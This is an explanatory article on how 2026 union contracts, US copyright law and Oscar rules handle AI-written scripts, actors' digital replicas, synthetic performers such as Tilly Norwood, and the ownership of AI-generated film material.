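If a studio generates a script with AI and hires a WGA writer to revise it, the studio must tell the writer that AI wrote the draft. It doesn't have to tell the guild, although the guild could ask about the practice at one of its meetings.

A studio can't pay a writer a rewrite fee for reworking an AI draft. The WGAE explains that she would count as the screenplay's first writer, which entitles her to a higher minimum. This should also rule out the "page-one rewrite", a new category in the 2026 contract that pays at least $57,500 on a high-budget film for replacing nearly all of an existing script. If nobody else works on the script, she should receive sole credit, and she can't lose the separated rights because of the AI draft.

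These rules remove most of the saving from the AI draft. Screenwriters usually earn a fee for each draft, so the studio pays the same minimum even if the AI draft halves the writer's work. The saving could be larger in television, where staff writers earn weekly pay and a faster script may mean fewer weeks, but the studio must still meet the minimum terms.

The studio can still generate fifty drafts with AI, pick its favourite and tell the writer to keep the plot. She would then get a first writer's pay and credit for a story she didn't choose, so her income is better protected than her creative role.

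The rule may also have a loophole, because it covers only AI text that nobody has previously published or exploited. A studio could publish an AI-generated novel and then hire a writer to adapt it, and the novel might count as source material. The guild would surely object if the novel had appeared online the week before, but the studio could cite the exception in its defense.

The studio could also try to film the draft without hiring a writer. The AI clauses set terms for the writers a studio hires, but they do not outright ban filming a script that no person wrote. The minimum staffing rules would be an obstacle on most television series. For a film, the bigger obstacle is that the studio might not own the script.

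### Consent and pay for digital replicas

An actor faces a different risk, because a studio can copy her face and voice. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) covers two kinds of digital replica. An employment-based replica comes from an actor's work on a film, for instance a body scan. An independently created replica depicts a recognisable actor whom the studio hasn't hired for the film. The studio needs her consent for this second kind unless the use has free-speech protection, as satire might.

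Before scanning an actor to make a digital replica, the studio must normally give her 48 hours' notice and get her written consent. It needs further consent to use the replica in scenes she didn't record, and that consent must include a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do. A clause allowing the studio to use her likeness however it wants wouldn't be enough.

To use the replica in another film, the studio has to ask her again and negotiate separately. It generally can't ask when it first hires her, so it can't make the job conditional on her agreeing to future films. Planned series, such as trilogies, are an exception. The studio owns the replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), but it can't use it without her consent and, in most cases, further payment.

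If the replica performs scenes that she would otherwise have performed in person, the basic calculation is:

replica pay = days she would have worked × her daily rate

An actor's daily rate can't be below the union minimum. Suppose a studio hires her for one day at $2,000, then uses her digital replica in scenes that would have taken another four days. It owes her $8,000 for the replica on top of her first day's pay, plus residuals if the scenes stay in the film. The studio may save on travel, costumes and crew time, but not on her wages.

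The formula has weaknesses. The studio estimates the number of days itself, although it must do so in good faith and use objective criteria. The studio owes nothing extra if her existing fee would have covered the work, or if it only moves her from the front seat of a car to the back in a scene she performed. Some highly paid actors who work for a flat fee also get no extra pay.

The 2026 contract closes several gaps, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The 2023 definition of a replica required the actor's physical participation, but the new one also covers replicas a studio makes from footage of the actor, without a scan. This matters for tools like InterPositive's, which learn from a production's daily footage.

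A studio may still alter a performance without new consent if the result stays close to what the actor performed or to the script, but only a script the actor received by the last day they performed the scene now counts. Under the 2023 wording, a studio might have rewritten the script afterwards and claimed that the altered scene followed it.

Studios must also pay at least the day rate for an independently created replica, and they can't use replicas that require the actor's consent to get around a strike. For films that start shooting from July 2027, studios will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub her performance into another language. That gives the original actor control over her voice but doesn't guarantee work for the dubbing actor whom the replica replaces.

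A studio must now have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan an actor. This protection is weak because the studio doesn't automatically have to tell the actor the reason. Actors got almost the same terms as writers on AI training. The studio must notify the union of certain paid licences and discuss them if asked.

### Tilly Norwood

Unlike a replica, a synthetic performer doesn't copy a particular real person, so there is no obvious person to ask for permission or to pay. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, a photorealistic woman in her twenties created by Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch actor and producer who runs the London studio Particle6. Norwood first appeared in July 2025, in a video that Sobhanian's *Tilly Norwood* describes as a 20-second teaser.

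That September, Van der Velden presented Norwood at a film industry conference in Zurich, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Hollywood performers union condemns AI-generated ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood* (2025). She suggested that an agency might sign the character within months. Emily Blunt was among the actors who objected. On 30 September, SAG-AFTRA said it opposed "the replacement of human performers by synthetics", as Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025) reports. Van der Velden had already defended the character on social media as "experimentation, not substitution".

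SAG-AFTRA accused Norwood's makers of using "stolen performances" to put actors out of work, objecting both to how developers train AI and to what producers do with it. It also reminded producers that the 2023 contract already required them to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*.

By July 2026 Norwood was due to star in a feature film, *Misaligned*. In CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, Van der Velden said that her team had grown sixfold since she turned to AI and that the new staff included actors. This is evidence that an AI production can employ people, but a small company can grow sixfold without hiring many. The growth figure also doesn't show how many people would have worked on the same films without AI.

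On its website *Tilly Norwood*, Particle6 now presents the character as an "awareness project" and calls for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. Van der Velden may well want such rules, but the character's starring role in a feature film could still have gone to an actor.

### "Significant additional value"

Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to propose a "Tilly Tax" in the 2026 talks. It would have required a production that used a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. Studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the AMPTP found this unacceptable because the use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical for the studios.

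The two sides agreed instead on a principle "strongly favoring human performances." Producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They have to show this value compared with both a human performance and what a digital replica could do.

The comparison with replicas may be the strongest part of the rule. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that replicas and synthetics have very similar capabilities. If he is right, a producer who can't put a person in a burning building could usually use a consenting actor's replica instead, and would have to pay the actor under the contract.

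The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", and the most likely dispute is over whether saving money counts. A studio might argue that the $50,000 it saves on an actor will pay for a better battle scene. SAG-AFTRA could answer that the synthetic performer itself has to improve the film, because otherwise almost any cheap replacement would pass. The union's reading better fits a rule meant to favour human performers, but an arbitrator might disagree.

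If the union believes a studio has broken the rule, it can go to arbitration and seek damages. These are not necessarily limited to what an actor would have earned. To see why this matters, suppose the role would have paid $30,000, damages could not exceed that amount, and the union won half its cases:

expected damages = 0.5 × $30,000 = $15,000

The studio would then save money on average by breaking the rule, leaving aside legal costs. Higher damages can remove that saving, but the contract doesn't specify how high they should be.

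Members approved the contract with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so about 18% of eligible members voted for it. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, which is a long time to rely on an undefined phrase while video models improve every few months. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, sees an advantage in leaving the phrase undefined, because the union and studios can work out what it means on real projects and write firmer rules next time.

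### A hypothetical case: the synthetic hotel manager

Suppose a producer wants to use AI to generate a hotel manager who appears in six scenes of a studio's detective film. The rule applies if she gives a clear impression of being a real actor, isn't recognisable as a particular person, has no human voice, and the studio has hired nobody for the role. If the studio hires an actor to voice her, she is no longer a "synthetic" under the contract.

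The producer must notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain with it. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process, including any arbitration, to take about a month, which is a serious inconvenience for a film with a fixed shooting schedule. The contract gives the union time to object before audiences see the film, but it doesn't require the studio to tell them that the manager is synthetic.

The producer would struggle to show significant additional value, because a human actor can easily play a hotel manager. The producer would have a stronger case if the manager turned out to be a robot, since Crabtree-Ireland has mentioned synthetic characters as a possible justification. If the manager had to fall from the roof, the union would ask why the studio couldn't use an actor's replica or a stunt performer.

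If the union agrees to the synthetic performer, no actor automatically receives money. Any payment depends on what the union and the studio negotiate. If the studio breaks the rule, the union can seek damages.

The studio has other options that don't require this test. It could hire an actor for one day and, with her consent, use her replica in the remaining scenes, paying her for the days she would have worked. It could also replace the manager with a talking dog, since the rule covers characters that look like human performers. (The script might need some revision.)

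### Directors and crews

The Directors Guild of America's 2023 contract established that generative AI is not a person and can't take over guild members' duties. Studios also agreed to consult directors before using AI for creative elements of their films. The contract was due to expire on 30 June 2026, and the guild began talks on a new one on 11 May. TheWrap expected AI protections to be a key issue.

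Most film crews belong to IATSE, whose main contract with the studios runs to 31 July 2027. The contract lets studios require crew members to use AI, which they can't require of writers. But a studio may not make an employee write prompts in a way that displaces another employee covered by the contract.

This gives crews some protection, but it is hard to apply. In the earlier hypothetical, a production designer used an image generator and hired one concept artist instead of three. The production never employed the other two, so it isn't clear that the designer displaced them. IATSE also negotiated these terms in 2024, when video models were much worse, and the terms stay in place until 2027 unless the two sides agree to change them sooner.

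Voice actors in television animation have a separate contract. Lang (2026) reported in October, in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, that SAG-AFTRA members would vote on a new contract with expanded AI protections.

### Who owns what AI makes?

US copyright law requires a human author. The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with his AI system as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal a year later.

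The appeals court relied on how the Copyright Act treats authors. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, can pass to the author's surviving spouse or children, and transfers through a signed document. These rules make sense only if authors are people. A company can own the copyright in its employees' work, but a person still has to create that work.

Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine created the picture on its own, so the case didn't settle how much a person using AI has to contribute. The Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give users enough control over current AI systems to count as authors of the results. Its example was a detailed prompt for a cat in a robe smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed or pose, so the system chose them, and it also gave the cat a human hand.

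A person can still get copyright in her own contribution. If she draws a character and AI alters the drawing, copyright protects the parts of her work that people can still see in the result. She can also get copyright in her creative changes to AI images, or in how she selects and arranges them. She keeps the copyright in her own work if she uses AI to help with it, for example to remove an unwanted object from a shot.

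Critics think the Copyright Office undervalues prompting. The artist Jason Allen wrote at least 624 prompts for one picture and sued the Office in 2024 after it refused to register the image unless he excluded the AI-generated parts. His best argument is that photographers also get copyright in pictures they don't fully control. The Office answers that a photographer has more direct control over the result, while someone who keeps changing a prompt may mostly be choosing from what the system offers.

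Now suppose a studio makes a science fiction film from a human script, with many AI-generated images. A person edits it, and the Office's approach would probably lead to these results:

| Part of the film | How the studio made it | Protected by US copyright? |
|---|---|---|
| Plot and dialogue | A writer wrote them | Yes |
| City in the background | A model generated it from a prompt | Not on its own |
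| Monster | An artist drew it and a model animated it | The artist's visible work is |
| Sequence of shots | An editor selected and arranged them | Yes, if the choices are creative |
| Whole film | People combined human and AI material | Yes, but this doesn't extend to the AI material on its own |

The studio could still sue someone who put the whole film online, because that would copy the script and the editing. It would have a much weaker claim against a rival that copied only the city. When registering the film, the studio would have to identify and exclude any AI-generated material that was more than trivial.

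The studio could have a more serious problem with the monster if no artist had drawn it. A studio may earn more from toys of a popular character than from some of its films, and copyright might not stop another company from selling toys based on a fully AI-generated design. Trademark law could help, but it protects a brand rather than every drawing of the monster. Studios therefore have a good commercial reason to have a person design the characters they hope to use for decades.

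### Does copyright give studios a reason to keep people?

Albert Cheng of Amazon MGM Studios told Axios that the studio can only protect its copyright if there are "human inputs in all parts of the creative process", and gave this as one reason for his promise to keep using people.

He is right that a studio has reason to avoid generating everything. If one prompt produced an entire film, Amazon might have no copyright in it and little power to stop other companies from showing it. A studio that depends on exclusive rights would be foolish to take that risk with an expensive film.

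But copyright law doesn't require a person to make every part of a film. For example, the Copyright Office's report says a film with AI-generated effects or background art can still have copyright as a whole. Amazon could therefore generate every background with AI and lose only its claim to those backgrounds as separate works.

Copyright also depends on what people contribute, not how many of them there are. A script by one writer receives the same protection as a script by eight. A production designer who substantially reworks an image may give the studio a copyright in her changes, so the studio doesn't need two more concept artists for that purpose. Cheng's reason supports keeping some writers and designers, but it only weakly supports keeping their assistants.

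Copyright is an even weaker deterrent to replacing actors. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected an actor's claim to a separate copyright in her five-second performance in a film. Copyright could still protect the script and editing of a film with synthetic performers. The studio might have trouble owning a synthetic star's appearance, which would matter if it wanted to build a series around the character. For a minor character in one film, SAG-AFTRA's contract is a much stronger deterrent than copyright.

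Copyright is also worth more the longer a work will earn money. A major studio expects a successful film to sell for decades. A company that makes a phone drama for $3,000 and earns most of the revenue in the first two weeks may care much less if somebody copies the drama later. So copyright is likely to protect jobs best on major studio productions, which already employ the most people.

### The Oscars

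The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, has its own rules on AI for films released in 2026. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and requires a screenplay to have a human author to compete for a writing award. The Academy can ask filmmakers for more information about how they used generative AI and what people contributed.

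The new Oscars rules exclude synthetic performers from the acting awards but don't ban them from competing films, so the headline of TheWrap's *Oscars Rule Changes Ban AI Actors and Overhaul International Submission Process* is slightly misleading. A film with a synthetic hotel manager could still compete for best picture, and its human actors could still be nominated. Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) reports that the Academy told NPR its rules had to evolve for AI, as they had for sound, colour and computer-generated images.

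The Academy also didn't explain in its announcement how much AI text a "human-authored" screenplay can contain. Surely a writer who asks a chatbot for a character's name remains eligible and a producer who changes three words of a generated script doesn't. The lighthouse writer's case is less clear. She has sole credit under the union contract but has kept much of an AI draft, so the Academy would probably have to ask what she changed.

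The rules give studios that want awards a reason to hire human writers and leading actors. They do little to protect crowd artists or supporting actors whom nobody expects to win an Oscar, and nothing to protect anyone on productions that don't compete for one.

### Productions outside the rules

Union contracts bind only the companies that sign them. An independent producer who hasn't signed can generate a character without notifying SAG-AFTRA, and the producer of a foreign film may never deal with an American union. SAG-AFTRA can order its members not to work for such producers, which is a powerful threat when a film needs a famous actor but a weaker one when it doesn't.

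Actors also have less protection in short dramas for phones, which are among the cheapest programmes to make with AI. Until SAG-AFTRA and the studios agree on better terms, pay is negotiable and many of the usual protections don't apply. If a major studio starts making these dramas on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask to discuss terms, according to the Association of Talent Agents. If the talks fail, it can publish recommendations for actors who negotiate individually.

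Legislation could reach companies that haven't signed a contract. In June 2026, SAG-AFTRA members were asking Congress in an open letter to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised AI replicas of people's voices and likenesses (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). The bill would help a non-union actor whose face a producer copied, but not one who lost a role to an invented face.

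Some states already have laws about replacing performers with AI. California restricts vague contract clauses that let an employer replace a performer with a replica, and a newer California law requires advertisements to disclose synthetic performers, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*. Disclosure lets viewers object, but a company can comply without hiring any actors.

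A studio can follow every union rule and still need fewer people. IATSE's contract sets pay and conditions for working carpenters, but it can't require a production to build a set instead of generating it with AI.

Writers can also lose work because a studio never commissions it. Suppose a studio used to pay ten writers each year for one script apiece, then film one of the ten. Now it generates ten drafts with AI, discards nine and hires one writer to revise the other. It has followed the rules if it tells her about the AI, pays her as the first writer and gives her sole credit. The other nine writers each lose a job, but they have no contract with the studio and may never find out.
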